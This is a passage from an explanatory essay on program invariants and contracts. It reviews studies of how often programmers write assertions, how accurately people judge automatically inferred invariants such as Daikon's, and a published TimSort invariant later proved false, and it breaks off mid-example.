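In the circle example, the faulty program calculates a radius of 13 when it should be 5. If r is 20, both numbers are below r, so the answer is still right. If r is 4, both are above r, and the answer is right again. The output is wrong only when r is at least 5 and less than 13. A check on the radius itself would fail in all of these cases, so it can expose the fault on inputs where every version gives the same correct answer.

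Like the voting system, reviewers who judge a plan by its predicted results can miss an error in an intermediate quantity, because a simulation of the plan may still end well in every run. An invariant that includes that quantity gives reviewers a chance to notice the error.

### From run-time checks to invariants in proofs

The students' task was easier in one respect than writing an invariant for a proof, because a run-time check is useful even if it fails in only some of the states where the program has gone wrong. It doesn't have to be inductive or imply that the whole program is correct. But unlike the students at Clemson, they had no verifier to show them what was missing, which made that part of the task harder.

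Running a program with checks therefore gives only partial information about an invariant. If a correctly written check fails, the program has reached a state where the statement is false, so the statement is not an invariant. A counterexample to induction is less conclusive, because it may start from a state the program can never reach. But a check that never fails doesn't show that the statement holds in unvisited states or that it is inductive. At the depot, a check that a + b ≤ 100 would pass every day for years without showing either.

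Unvisited states matter more when a fault can be confined to a small region of inputs. In a paper included in Knight's report, Paul Ammann and Knight mapped the inputs on which some of the interceptor programs failed. They varied two inputs across a grid, kept the rest fixed, and marked the points where the program gave a wrong answer. Grid points 0.2 apart were close enough to show the shape of one fault's region, but for another fault they had to be 0.000001 apart, although the radar coordinates range from −40 to 40. The first region had about 40 billion times the area of the second. The program failed at every grid point inside each region. Tests on inputs just outside the smaller region would produce only correct answers.

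A proof covers such regions because it covers every state the model allows. It would also have stopped the false alarms, since a verifier can't prove a false statement about the program. But it would not have prevented the mistakes that made checks ineffective, because a proof can be sound even when the reviewer has approved the wrong property. A verifier will prove a true statement about the wrong three points. It will also prove an assertion in a branch that the program enters only when its answer is right. And if the specification defines "fits inside the circle" with the same faulty formula as the program, the proof will succeed because the program does what the specification requires.

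The programs and the checks also depended on the same requirements document. If it had given the wrong condition for launching a missile, all 27 programs could have agreed on the wrong answer, and a check that followed the document would have passed. This gap is serious because safety engineers who studied accidents involving computers blamed poor foresight in design and errors in specifications more than anything else, according to *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986).

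There, Leveson suggests proving less than full correctness. A proof of correctness must show that the program always produces the right result, while a proof of safety divides the incorrect states into dangerous and safe ones and shows only that the program cannot reach a dangerous one. For the interceptor, the dangerous states might include launching a missile when there is no target, while a wrong radius that doesn't affect the decision would be incorrect but safe. People often find it easier to say what must never happen than to describe everything a program should do, and the few safety proofs that existed in 1986 seemed to take much less work. However, the method assumes that every state the designers count as correct is also safe, and that someone has thought of all the dangers.

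One technique Leveson describes starts from the dangerous states and works backwards, looking for earlier states from which the system could still reach either a dangerous state or a safe one. Designers then block the steps that lead to danger. The search doesn't establish whether the system can ever reach those earlier states, so designers may block an accident that could never have happened. Leveson considers this harmless, and possibly useful if something fails while the system is running.

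At the depot, this would mean changing the system instead of strengthening the claim. Suppose the store refuses any delivery of q units that would make a + b + q greater than 100. Then a + b ≤ 100 is inductive by itself, because shipping lowers a and the store accepts a delivery only if the total stays within the limit. The troublesome state a = 60, b = 40, t = 10 still satisfies the claim, but the store would turn the 10 units away. The rule is never triggered in the depot as modelled, but in the real depot it would stop ten extra units sent through a supplier's mistake, which the model leaves out. However, somebody has to write this run-time check, and if they make the kind of mistake that caused the students' false alarms, the store will turn away goods it has room for.

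## Contracts and assertions in working code

The students in the missile-interceptor experiment wrote checks because the researchers asked them to. Working programmers mostly decide for themselves whether to write contracts and assertions, and several research teams have counted how often they do. These counts are good evidence of what programmers are used to writing and reading, but weaker evidence of ability, because a programmer who could write a good invariant may have no reason to.

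### How much code has contracts

Bertrand Meyer designed the programming language Eiffel around contracts. It has keywords for preconditions, postconditions, class invariants and loop invariants, and can check them all while a program runs. In *Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?*, Chalin (2006) counted the assertions in 85 Eiffel projects totalling 7.9 million lines, more than half of them from five proprietary projects. Assertions made up 5.0% of the code. Chalin also cites an estimate by Tony Hoare that 1% of the lines in Microsoft Office were assertions, and a survey in which developers' own estimates averaged 3.2%. Eiffel programmers seem to write more assertions than others, but this may be because people who like contracts choose Eiffel. Even so, 52% of the Eiffel classes contained no assertions, although some of these will have inherited contracts from other classes.

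In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) followed 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through 7,700 revisions, or more than 260 million lines counting every revision separately. In most of the projects, over a third of the classes and routines (methods or functions) had contracts. That figure describes a committed minority, because the researchers looked for projects that used contracts, and some of those they found were verification tools. They also screened 44 Java projects that officially used JML, a contract notation for Java, and only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify.

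In *Contracts in the Wild*, Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues (2017) examined 6,934 versions of 176 Java programs. They chose the programs from among the most popular in Maven Central, a public repository, without selecting for contracts. Java has no full notation for contracts, so they searched for 25 kinds of substitute, such as code that raises an error when a caller supplies an unsuitable value. The median program had about two contract elements for every 100 methods. Sixteen programs had none, and a few programs accounted for most of the total.

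Two other teams counted plain assertions, leaving out test files. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues (2015), in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and dropped 31 whose programmers had added fewer than ten assertions. In the remaining 69 projects, 7.6% of functions contained an assertion, according to figures they later corrected. Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, applied the same threshold to Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. The 185 projects that met it had almost two million methods, of which only 1.5% contained an assertion.

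### What the contracts check

Three of the corpora can be used to compare kinds of contract. The C# figures come from a study of 90 programs by Todd Schiller and colleagues, which Dietrich and colleagues summarise.

| Code | Preconditions | Postconditions | Class invariants | Null checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Eiffel projects | 50% | 40% | 7% | 35% |
| 90 C# programs | 68% | 26% | 6% | about 73% |
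| 176 Java programs, latest versions | 99% | 0.5% | 0.4% | not counted |

The Java row exaggerates the contrast. Dietrich and colleagues counted nearly every error raised for a bad value as a precondition, and left 3,284 assertions unclassified because they couldn't tell which kind each one was. Even if all of those were postconditions, preconditions would still outnumber postconditions by nearly seven to one. Estler and colleagues found no strong preference for any kind of contract among their committed users, though preconditions tended to have more clauses.

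The last column counts null checks, the simplest sort of contract. A variable that should refer to an object can instead be null, which means it refers to nothing, and a program that tries to use the missing object will usually crash. A null check at the depot might confirm that a delivery has a delivery note, but not that the quantity on the note is right. In Eiffel, 45% of the precondition lines and 49% of the class-invariant lines included a null check, but only 20% of the postcondition lines did. Some of these lines may also have checked something else.

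Assertions inside routines are more varied. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes in Linux or the MySQL database system that also added assertions. They could connect the assertions to the fix in half of the cases. The most common kinds were checks on the state of the system (23) and comparisons with null or zero (19). One MySQL assertion, for example, confirmed that a transaction had restarted successfully after the program inserted a large batch of data. Kochhar and Lo sorted 575 Java methods into eight groups by how they used assertions. Besides null checks, they found checks that a file exists, that a process is in the right state, that the program holds a lock, and that two lists have the same length. Most of these confirm that conditions are right for the next operation, rather than describing a relation that every step of the program preserves.

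In a 1949 passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, Alan Turing proposed that programmers write assertions to help whoever has to check the program. The checker could confirm each assertion separately, and the correctness of the whole program would easily follow. A plan reviewer needs assertions of this kind. Null checks are also easy to confirm one at a time, but confirming them doesn't show that the whole program is correct.

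Chalin found only 412 loop invariants in the 7.9 million lines of Eiffel, or one for every 19,000 lines, and suspects that they are rare because useful ones are hard to write. The language may be part of the reason. Eiffel's assertions had no quantifiers, so programmers couldn't directly write a claim such as "every entry before position k is in order", which many loop invariants need. They could write a separate function to test the claim and call it from the assertion, or they could put the claim in a comment, which the computer ignores. About 14% of the loop-invariant lines were comments, compared with 9% of the postcondition lines and 1% of the precondition lines.

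In one of Chalin's examples, a library routine takes a list of true-or-false values and reports whether exactly one is true. Its postcondition has formal clauses for lists of no values, one value and two values, but gives the general rule for longer lists only in a comment. A person reading the contract would see the rule, but a testing tool or verifier would not use it, so a version that gave the wrong answer for every list of three or more values would still satisfy the formal clauses.

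### Contracts and changing code

A plan may be revised several times before it is approved, and a reviewer would want the specification to keep up. Estler and colleagues found that programmers often changed the body of a routine but rarely changed its contract. They take this as support for the principle that a routine's guarantees to callers should stay fixed while the code behind them changes. Programmers who neglected their contracts would produce the same pattern, but Dietrich and colleagues found some evidence against neglect. The number of methods in the median Java program grew by 68.5% between its first and last versions, while the number of contract elements per method stayed about the same, so programmers must have kept adding them. Assertions inside functions were much less stable. In the C and C++ projects, programmers later changed or deleted 65% of the assertions they had added.

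When contracts do change, code that relies on them can break. Dietrich and colleagues found 2,777 cases in which a new version of a program had stricter requirements for calling a method, so code that had used the method properly might now fail. They caution that many of these changes may only have stated requirements that already existed. In a few cases, the new version removed a guarantee. For example, version 1.7.9 of slf4j, a library for recording what programs do, dropped version 1.7.8's guarantee that a certain method would never return null, although programmers would expect such a minor update to be safe.

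Estler and colleagues illustrate how contracts evolve with a small invented class that keeps measurements in a list. The second version adds an invariant that the list is never empty. But the routine that creates an object still gives it a new list, which would normally be empty, so the invariant is false before anyone has used the object. In the terms of the depot example, initiation fails. The class is simplified pseudo-code and none of the findings depend on it, but the five researchers, who specialise in contracts and include the designer of Eiffel, seem to have overlooked the error.

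### Whether assertions go with fewer faults

If assertions reliably reduced faults, that would suggest programmers choose them well. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two commercial components at Microsoft. Files with a higher density of assertions had a lower density of faults, and assertions had caught a large percentage of the faults in the bug database. According to Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, the team looked for code whose developers had used assertions heavily and uniformly, and whose records linked each fault to a file. Such developers may well also be careful in other ways that reduce faults.

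Casalnuovo and colleagues first reported a similar but much weaker link in their C and C++ projects, after allowing for the size of each function and the number of people who had worked on it. They then discovered that they had counted some assertions towards the wrong function. They had matched changes to functions using the heading that the version-control system Git prints above each change, but when a programmer adds a new function, this heading often names the function above it. In *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (2015), they repeated the analysis with a better tool. The share of functions with assertions rose from 4.6% to 7.6%, and assertions were now associated with slightly more faults instead of slightly fewer. The difference was so small that they concluded there was no evidence of an effect.

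Kochhar and Lo report that in Java, a method's first assertion is associated with a 3.2% reduction in faults. They treat this as confirming the original result for C and C++, without mentioning the correction. They also extracted method names with the same Git options as the original study, so their data may contain the same kind of error.

Even a sound correlation between assertions and faults would be hard to interpret. Assertions may prevent faults, but they also expose faults that would otherwise go unrecorded, and programmers often add them to code that has already had problems.

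One result that held after the correction was that people who had made a larger share of the changes to a function were more likely to add assertions to it. Kochhar and Lo found the same in Java, where the median share was 50% for developers who added assertions to a method and 33% for those who didn't. Casalnuovo and colleagues had expected this because they thought a good assertion requires commitment to the code and an understanding of its logic. A plan reviewer usually hasn't worked on the plan and would have to gain that understanding by reading it.

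### A weak contract and a stronger one

A better way to test the usefulness of contracts is to change them without changing the code. Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) did this in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* with 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of lists, trees and similar structures that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years. The researchers kept nearly all of the library's existing preconditions, which they thought were good, and replaced its postconditions and class invariants with much stronger ones.

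One of the routines inserts a second list into the current list, just after a marker called the cursor. If the current list is b, a, r, t, the cursor is on the r and the second list is o, n, e, the result should be b, a, r, o, n, e, t. The original postcondition has two clauses:

- The new length is the old length plus the length of the second list.
- The cursor is at the same position as before.

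Both clauses are true of every correct insertion, but they can also be true of a wrong one. Suppose the current list is f, o, l, d, the second list is u, n, and the cursor is at position 0, before the first letter. The result should be u, n, f, o, l, d. The library's code had a fault that showed up only in this position, and it produced f, u, n, o, l, d. The postcondition still holds, because this list has 4 + 2 = 6 letters and the cursor is still at 0. It would hold for any six letters with the cursor at 0.

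The stronger postcondition requires the new list to consist of the first i letters of the old list, then the second list, then the rest of the old list, where i is the cursor's original position. With i = 0, this means u, n followed by f, o, l, d. The faulty result doesn't match, and an automatic testing tool found the fault. The Clemson students corrected their queue invariant in much the same way. Another new clause allows the routine to change only the contents of the current list, so the cursor and the second list must stay as they were. Students at Åbo often forgot to state what stays the same, and Polikarpova and colleagues say that Eiffel programmers rarely list everything that doesn't change, because doing so is tedious.

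The researchers then ran 1,680 hours of random tests, some with the old contracts and some with the new. The old contracts revealed 48 genuine faults in the code and the new ones revealed 103, including 62 that the old contracts could not have revealed however long the tests ran. The library's developers accepted 107 of the 110 different faults found in all as bugs they should fix. The new contracts also meant more to write and read, as the ratio of specification to code rose from 0.2 to 0.46.

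Stronger class invariants also made faults easier to trace. A set must not contain the same item twice, but the original invariant for one kind of set allowed duplicates. The routine for replacing an item could create one because it never checked whether the new item was already in the set. With the old contracts, the tests detected the error only when another routine removed an item and left its duplicate behind, so the failure pointed to the wrong routine. With the new invariant, the tests failed as soon as the replacement created the duplicate, which was the step that didn't preserve the invariant.

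The tests also exposed 15 errors in the original contracts, which had about 1,800 clauses. Tests can reveal a contract that requires something false, but not one that requires too little, and weak contracts were by far the larger problem here. A person who reviews a weak contract clause by clause can also miss the problem, because every clause is correct. To notice the fault in the insertion routine, the reviewer has to ask which wrong results the contract would still allow.

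Software can suggest some of the missing clauses. In 2009, Polikarpova, Ilinca Ciupa and Meyer compared the contracts that programmers had written for 25 classes with those inferred by Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and proposes statements that were true each time. According to a summary by Casalnuovo and colleagues, Daikon produced more valid assertions than the programmers had, but it missed some of theirs, and about a third of its suggestions were wrong or irrelevant. Combining the two sets would give a fuller contract if someone could remove the wrong and irrelevant suggestions.

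### Why strong contracts are rare

In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), Meyer cites Chalin's study as confirmation that programmers include contracts naturally once they have a notation and a method, and he rejects the view that most can't write anything stronger than a null check. Meyer has an obvious stake in this. Chalin's programmers had also chosen Eiffel, so we can't infer from the study what others would do with the same tools.

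A small experiment by Polikarpova and colleagues is more direct evidence of ability. They asked one undergraduate to follow their method and write strong contracts for nine classes in a C# library that had none. The student wrote 143 postcondition clauses, 23 class-invariant clauses and six precondition clauses. The researchers judged this work about as correct and complete as their own, and tests based on it found nine faults. The experiment had only one student, and the researchers who graded the work had invented the method. The classes were also unusually easy to specify, because mathematics already has exact descriptions of lists and trees, and has none for supply chains or hospitals. Still, the experiment shows that someone without long experience can write strong contracts when given a method and a reason to use it.

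Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, blamed the low use of assertions on tools that fitted badly into programmers' working environments and on poor knowledge of which assertions find faults. More than twenty years later, Dietrich and colleagues suggested similar reasons for low use in Java: too many competing notations, too few tools, and a fear that checks slow programs down. Programmers also write separate tests, which do much of what postconditions do by comparing a routine's results with the expected answers.

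Incentives may also explain why preconditions are so much more common than postconditions. A failed precondition is the fault of whoever called the routine, while a failed postcondition is the fault of whoever wrote it. A popular library's developer can therefore save a lot of work by writing preconditions, because they show that many reported bugs are in the caller's code, whereas postconditions mainly expose the developer's own mistakes. Developers could have written more postconditions. When Schiller and colleagues ran Daikon on C# programs whose developers had strongly favoured preconditions, it inferred more postconditions than preconditions.

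Loop invariants were scarce even though Eiffel gave them a keyword, as it did preconditions. This is the best argument that ability matters too, but again programmers had little to gain. A routine's loop invariant isn't visible to its callers, and checking one on every pass can make a program much slower. Loop invariants are mainly used in proofs, and in 2006 a tool for checking Eiffel's assertions without running the program was still under development. The counts therefore don't show how many of these programmers could have written a sound loop invariant, but they suggest that few had much practice. A plan reviewer recruited from among experienced programmers might therefore have read thousands of contracts but hardly any inductive invariants.

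## Readers sorting correct invariants from incorrect ones

A plan reviewer would mostly read invariants that a machine had written. Software testers have faced a similar job since about 2000, when tools began to infer invariants from running programs. Some of the inferred invariants are false, so somebody has to find and remove them. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) measured how well 30 students could do this by reading alone. The students accepted many false invariants and rejected many true ones.

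### How Daikon infers invariants

The invariants came from Daikon, the tool that other researchers compared with Eiffel programmers. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) explain how it works in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. A user runs the program on a set of tests, and Daikon records the values of the variables whenever execution enters or leaves a routine. It has templates for 75 kinds of statement, such as "x is never zero", "x lies between these two limits" and "this list is sorted". It fills in the templates with the program's variables and drops a statement as soon as a recorded value contradicts it. Daikon then removes statements that follow from others, and statements that could easily have survived by chance, such as "x is never zero" when it recorded x only twice.

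The test for chance helps when there are too few observations, but not when the observations are too much alike. If the store never held more than 50 units in a thousand runs of the depot, Daikon could propose b ≤ 50, which is false. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case from a C# program, where a method adds a number to a counter. The tests called the method only once for each counter, so Daikon inferred that the counter is always 0 beforehand and equals the added number afterwards. Most programmers would reject both statements immediately, but other false invariants are much harder to spot.

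### Thirty students and three classes

Eleven of the students were graduate students at KAIST, a South Korean university, and 19 were undergraduates at Kyungpook National University. Each student worked on one of three small Java classes, which represented a stack, a matrix and a polynomial. (A program adds and removes items only at the top of a stack.) Staats and colleagues ran Daikon on 1,000 random tests of each class and kept the postconditions and class invariants, which left each student 84 to 127 to judge. They removed the preconditions because a tester can't tell from the code how its author meant other people to use it.

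The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the code and writing five invariants of their own. They then marked each of Daikon's invariants on paper as correct or incorrect, and could leave one blank if they were unsure or ran out of time. The undergraduates had 35 minutes, or about 25 seconds per invariant. The graduates had an hour, or between 28 and 42 seconds per invariant.

The researchers told the students to assume the code was correct. They presented the task as preparation for regression testing, in which a tester uses invariants from the old version of a program to check that a new version still behaves the same way. The students therefore had to judge whether each invariant matched what the class did, and the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise the right property to check.

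Students misjudged on average between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct invariants and between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group. Staats and colleagues had expected students to accept incorrect invariants, since spotting one means thinking of a case where it fails. They were surprised that students also rejected so many correct ones, because that requires believing in a counterexample that doesn't exist.

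The answer key may mark a few false invariants as correct. The researchers tried about ten tools that might have proved the invariants, but none of them worked on this code. They instead tested each invariant with 100,000 more random tests and with 24 hours of tests from generators they had written for the purpose, and three of them read the invariants that passed. An invariant counted as correct if nobody could find a counterexample, so students who rejected a "correct" invariant that was actually false were right. Students who accepted an "incorrect" invariant were wrong, because the researchers had a counterexample to every one.

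The students differed more than the averages suggest. For the three graduates who had the stack class, the published percentages correspond to recognising 49, 50 and 51 of the 55 correct invariants, and 9, 12 and 29 of the 30 incorrect ones. All three would have seemed excellent reviewers on a test made up only of correct invariants, although two of them accepted most of the incorrect ones.

### An empty stack and a stored null

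Even a careful reader can misjudge a false invariant, as an example from a stack class shows. The class's top method returns the item at the top of the stack without removing it, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon incorrectly inferred that top returns null exactly when the stack is empty.

That statement is incorrect, even though it sounds like a description of what the method is for. The class lets a program put null on the stack as an ordinary item. If a program does this to an empty stack, the stack holds one item but top still returns null, so the result alone doesn't show whether the stack is empty. The recorded tests can't have exposed the difference, or Daikon would have dropped the statement. Staats and colleagues found this pattern among the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of students had misjudged.

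Another invariant misled students through its notation. When a program creates a matrix, it supplies a grid of numbers, which the new matrix stores. Under the invariant, the stored grid equals the supplied one. This is false if the program supplies null instead of a grid, because the invariant expresses "equals" with one of Daikon's own functions, which returns false when it compares null with null. The students had the function's definition on paper, but they had to think of looking at it, and the invariant seems too obvious to be worth checking.

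Students did better with a different trap in the matrix class. Some of its methods let outside code change the matrix's internal variables directly, so the recorded number of rows can stop matching the grid. This made many invariants about rows and columns false, and students recognised most of them as false. Perhaps this trap was easier to spot because the methods that cause it are visible in the code, while nothing in the stack's code draws attention to null as an item.

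Apart from such patterns, Staats and colleagues couldn't explain the errors. Students did no better on the small stack class than on the larger ones. An invariant's length, operators and number of variables didn't predict whether students misjudged it. Students' grades, years of programming and confidence in their understanding didn't predict how well they did either. No correlation was above 0.3, and none was consistent across the classes and groups. With three to seven students per class, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the missile-interceptor experiment also found that experience didn't predict success.

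Skill seemed to matter, even though students' records didn't predict it. In most of the comparisons, the students who correctly judged the hardest invariants also did best overall. An organisation that wanted good plan reviewers could therefore test candidates on invariants it already knows to be true or false, and include plenty of false ones.

### What acceptance is worth

Undergraduates given the stack class reviewed 55 correct and 30 incorrect invariants from Daikon, so 35% of the list was incorrect. They judged 74.5% of the correct invariants and 41.4% of the incorrect ones rightly. If every invariant gets a firm verdict, an average student accepts about 41 correct invariants (0.745 × 55) and about 18 incorrect ones (0.586 × 30). Of these 59 accepted invariants, 30% are incorrect, so the review lowers the incorrect share by only five percentage points and discards 14 correct invariants.

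The same calculation for the other classes and groups gives the last two columns of this table:

| Class and group | Correct invariants judged rightly | Incorrect invariants judged rightly | False share of the whole list | False share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, graduates | 90.9% | 55.5% | 35% | 21% |
| Matrix, graduates | 75.9% | 73.9% | 18% | 7% |
| Polynomial, graduates | 71.4% | 46.1% | 21% | 17% |
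| Stack, undergraduates | 74.5% | 41.4% | 35% | 30% |
| Matrix, undergraduates | 69.0% | 60.1% | 20% | 13% |
| Polynomial, undergraduates | 68.3% | 54.7% | 17% | 12% |

The graduates with the matrix class did best, and they removed about three quarters of the false invariants. Even so, one in 14 of the invariants they accepted would be false.

These figures may slightly understate the readers' accuracy because of the blanks. Staats and colleagues write that their statistics leave blanks out, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 55 and 30 so closely that the researchers probably counted blanks as errors. If so, the undergraduates left some of the 18 false invariants undecided instead of approving them, which is better as long as whoever receives the review doesn't treat a blank as approval.

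Using more reviewers filters out more false invariants but also rejects more true ones. Suppose three undergraduates review the stack invariants separately, and an invariant passes only if all three accept it. If their errors were independent, about 6 of the 30 false invariants would pass, along with 23 of the 55 true ones. The share of false invariants among those that passed would drop to 21%, but the reviewers would have rejected more than half of the true ones. In practice their errors would not be independent, because most people miss invariants like the one about null, so more false invariants would probably pass.

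The value of a review also depends on how accurate the original list was. Staats and colleagues report that, in the comparison of Daikon with Eiffel programmers, an average of 10% of Daikon's statements were false when there were plenty of tests. Reviewers with the undergraduates' error rates would reduce that to 8%. The share of false statements can be much higher for ordinary software. Hellendoorn and colleagues ran Daikon on 35 methods from seven C# projects and judged 499 of the resulting preconditions and postconditions by hand. They classified 31.7% as valid, 42.6% as invalid and 25.7% as irrelevant to the method. Of the relevant ones, 57% were false, and reviewers with the undergraduates' error rates would only reduce that to 51%.

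The people who did that judging were at least more consistent than the students, and may have been more reliable. All four had at least five years' experience in software development, and they read each method's documentation and related code. Two of them judged each invariant separately, and they disagreed on only about 25 of the 499, often over whether an invariant was relevant. After discussion, four disagreements remained. But both judges could have been wrong where they agreed, and nobody had an independent answer key. Nearly all the invariants they accepted were also very simple, such as null checks and comparisons with small numbers.

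Lack of time doesn't fully explain the students' results either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers spent roughly 100 seconds on each postcondition, about four times as long as the undergraduates. They recognized 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. This tendency to approve also appears in reviews of robot plans. The postconditions came from language models instead of Daikon, and described short, simple functions.

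### The same task with a checker

Ten years before the Korean experiments, programmers in the United States found false invariants fairly easy to remove. *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) reports a study of 41 programmers, most of them graduate students at MIT or the University of Washington. They had an average of almost 12 years' programming experience. Each worked on two of three small classes, one of which was the stack class that Staats and colleagues later used.

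These participants used ESC/Java, a static checker, which examines a program without running it. ESC/Java checks one method at a time. It assumes that the annotations (the invariants and contracts written in the code) hold for everything else, and tries to prove that the method satisfies its own annotations and can't crash. If it can't prove something, it prints a warning. Participants had an hour per class to add and delete annotations until the warnings stopped. Some started with almost no annotations, some with Daikon's suggestions already in the code, and some had help from Houdini, a tool that adds provable annotations in the background.

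Many of Daikon's suggestions were bad because the researchers deliberately gave it some very small sets of tests. With the smallest set, only 54% of its annotations for the stack class were right, a lower share than in the list the Korean students received. But by the time participants stopped, ESC/Java could verify 98% of the annotations in their versions of the stack class and one other class. Participants who started with poor suggestions did no worse on this measure than anyone else. In interviews, a majority said removing incorrect annotations was easy, although some complicated ones took a while to evaluate.

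Even unreliable suggestions were useful. Excluding the third class, which nobody finished, 71% of participants with either tool completed the task, compared with 36% of those with neither. Nimmer (2002) specifies in *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* that imprecise suggestions did not hinder people when they evaluated them with a static checker's help.

Staats and colleagues present their results as contradicting this earlier work, but the tasks were so different that both sets of results can be right. In the earlier work, ESC/Java checked a whole class in 5 to 15 seconds, less time than an undergraduate in Korea had for one invariant. Its warnings pointed to the suspicious annotations, so participants didn't have to decide where to look. They also didn't have to judge every annotation. Deleting a true annotation by mistake did no harm if the proof didn't need it,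 whereas rejecting a true invariant counted as an error for the Korean students.

ESC/Java can approve a false annotation because it doesn't account for numbers growing too large for the computer to store or loops running more than once. Still, it was much better than the Korean students at catching false annotations.

One false statement did fool some of Nimmer and Ernst's participants. A class for keeping items in separate groups gives each item a number and links it to a "parent" item in the same group. In the smaller sets of tests, every parent happened to have a lower number than its child, so Daikon proposed annotations based on this pattern. The textbook diagrams participants received showed the same pattern. As with the stored null, the false statement fitted everything they had seen, and some spent time trying to get the checker to verify it. Because the checker did not accept it,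 they lost time, whereas the Korean students would have ended up with a wrong answer.

Nimmer and Ernst print an annotated version of the stack class that includes nearly the same statement the Korean students wrongly accepted, that the method for removing the top item returns something other than null exactly when the stack wasn't empty. The statement is true in this version because another annotation specifies that stored items are never null. ESC/Java can verify that annotation only if a precondition forbids callers to put null on the stack. Ernst and colleagues point out that the stack class has no such requirement, and that Daikon infers it only because the tests never stored null.

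Whether the statement is true therefore depends on what other code is allowed to do. Staats and colleagues had removed the preconditions, so callers could store null. A checker can prove that the statement holds if null is banned, and can confirm that a particular program obeys the ban. Somebody still has to decide whether the ban is reasonable, just as the depot's owner has to decide whether to include theft in the model.

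### Whether an invariant is true and whether it is inductive

The Korean students judged whether invariants were true, not whether they were inductive. If their list had included the depot's claim a + b ≤ 100, they should have marked it "correct", even though it is not inductive. Nimmer and Ernst's participants had to produce annotations that could be proved one method at a time, but they could use ESC/Java to check whether they had succeeded. Research on checking inductiveness is about automating the check, and there appears to be no published experiment in which people judged, without a verifier, whether a supplied invariant was inductive.

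The results on truth are still relevant to judging whether an invariant is inductive, because a false invariant can't be. Either it is false at the start, or some permitted step breaks it. A reviewer who accepts a false invariant as inductive has therefore made at least one mistake about a starting state or a single step. Nobody has measured how often people would catch such a mistake if they checked each step instead of asking whether the statement seemed true.

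Checking steps could make some false invariants easier to catch. A reader who thinks about how programs use the stack has to imagine one that stores null in order to reject the claim about top. A reader who checks induction instead considers every state the invariants allow, whether or not any program would produce it. Unless something rules out null items, one of those states has null at the top of the stack, and calling top there shows that the claim is false. But this method also produces counterexamples that don't matter, such as the depot state with 110 units, and the reader then has to work out what to add to the invariant.

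Inductiveness is also harder to judge from a list. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a step may preserve one candidate only if others also hold. At the depot, a + b ≤ 100 fails the inductiveness check by itself but passes when a + b + t = 100 and t ≥ 0 are also on the list. Reviewers therefore have to judge the inductiveness of the statements together, even though they can judge the truth of each one separately.

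Houdini deals with this by starting with a large set of candidates, running the checker on them, and discarding those it can't prove. Since the proofs of other candidates may have depended on the discarded ones, Houdini runs the checker again on the smaller set, and repeats this until every remaining candidate is proved. Suppose it starts with a + b ≤ 100, a + b + t = 100, t ≥ 0 and b ≤ 50. The first round removes b ≤ 50, because a delivery can break it, and the other three survive. If a + b + t = 100 had been missing from the start, Houdini would have discarded a + b ≤ 100 as well, although it is true. Nimmer and Ernst explain that one missing annotation can cause Houdini to eliminate every other annotation that depends on it.

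The participants in their experiment had the same difficulty. They had little trouble with false annotations, but got stuck when ESC/Java could not verify a true one and they had to work out what else to add. They struggled most with the third class, a queue stored in a row of slots. When the queue reaches the last slot, it continues from the first, so the occupied slots may be in the middle of the row or split between its two ends. The proof required an invariant specifying which slots were empty in either case, and neither Daikon nor Houdini could suggest one. On average, 88% of the annotations participants left in the queue class were verifiable, but they had found only 64% of the ones they needed, and nobody finished within the hour.

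## Two published invariants that turned out to be false

The Korean students had less than a minute for each invariant and had only just seen the code, but experts with years to think have also believed false invariants. In two well-documented cases, an expert or a team published an invariant, other people built on it, and formal analysis later refuted it. One case involved TimSort, the sorting routine of Python, Java and Android, and the other involved Chord, a protocol that lets large numbers of computers find one another without a central server.

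### TimSort's stack of runs

Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in July 2002. It takes advantage of the partial order that real lists often have. The program goes through a list from left to right, divides it into runs, which are stretches that are already in order, and merges neighbouring runs until only one is left. Merging works best when the two runs have similar lengths, so the program doesn't merge every run as soon as it finds it. Instead, it keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs on a stack. Each time it adds a new run's length to the top, it checks whether to merge any of the last few runs.

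In the notes on the algorithm that Peters wrote for Python, A, B and C are the lengths of the last three runs, with C the newest. The program keeps merging until two rules hold:

- A > B + C
- B > C

If the first rule fails, the program merges B with the shorter of A and C. If only the second fails, it merges B and C.

Peters then extended the rules from the last three runs to the whole stack, "by induction". If every run is longer than the two above it combined, the lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the top of the stack down, so even an enormous list needs only a few dozen stack entries.

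The programmers who adapted TimSort for Java relied on this when they decided how much memory to reserve. Java's version lengthens short runs so that all of them, except possibly the last, have at least 16 items. Under the two rules, the smallest possible stack of four such runs has lengths 52, 34, 17 and 16, a total of 119 items. A list of fewer than 120 items therefore has no room for a fifth run, so four places are enough, and Java's version reserved five. It reserved 40 for lists of 119,151 items or more.

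### A run the program doesn't check again

In 2015, a team of Dutch and German researchers tried to prove that Java's version never crashes. They used KeY, a verifier for Java programs, and the proof failed because the first rule doesn't hold for the whole stack. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give a short example. Suppose the stack is 120, 80, 25, 20. Both rules hold throughout, since 120 is more than 80 + 25, 80 is more than 25 + 20, and each run is longer than the next. Now the program adds a run of 30:

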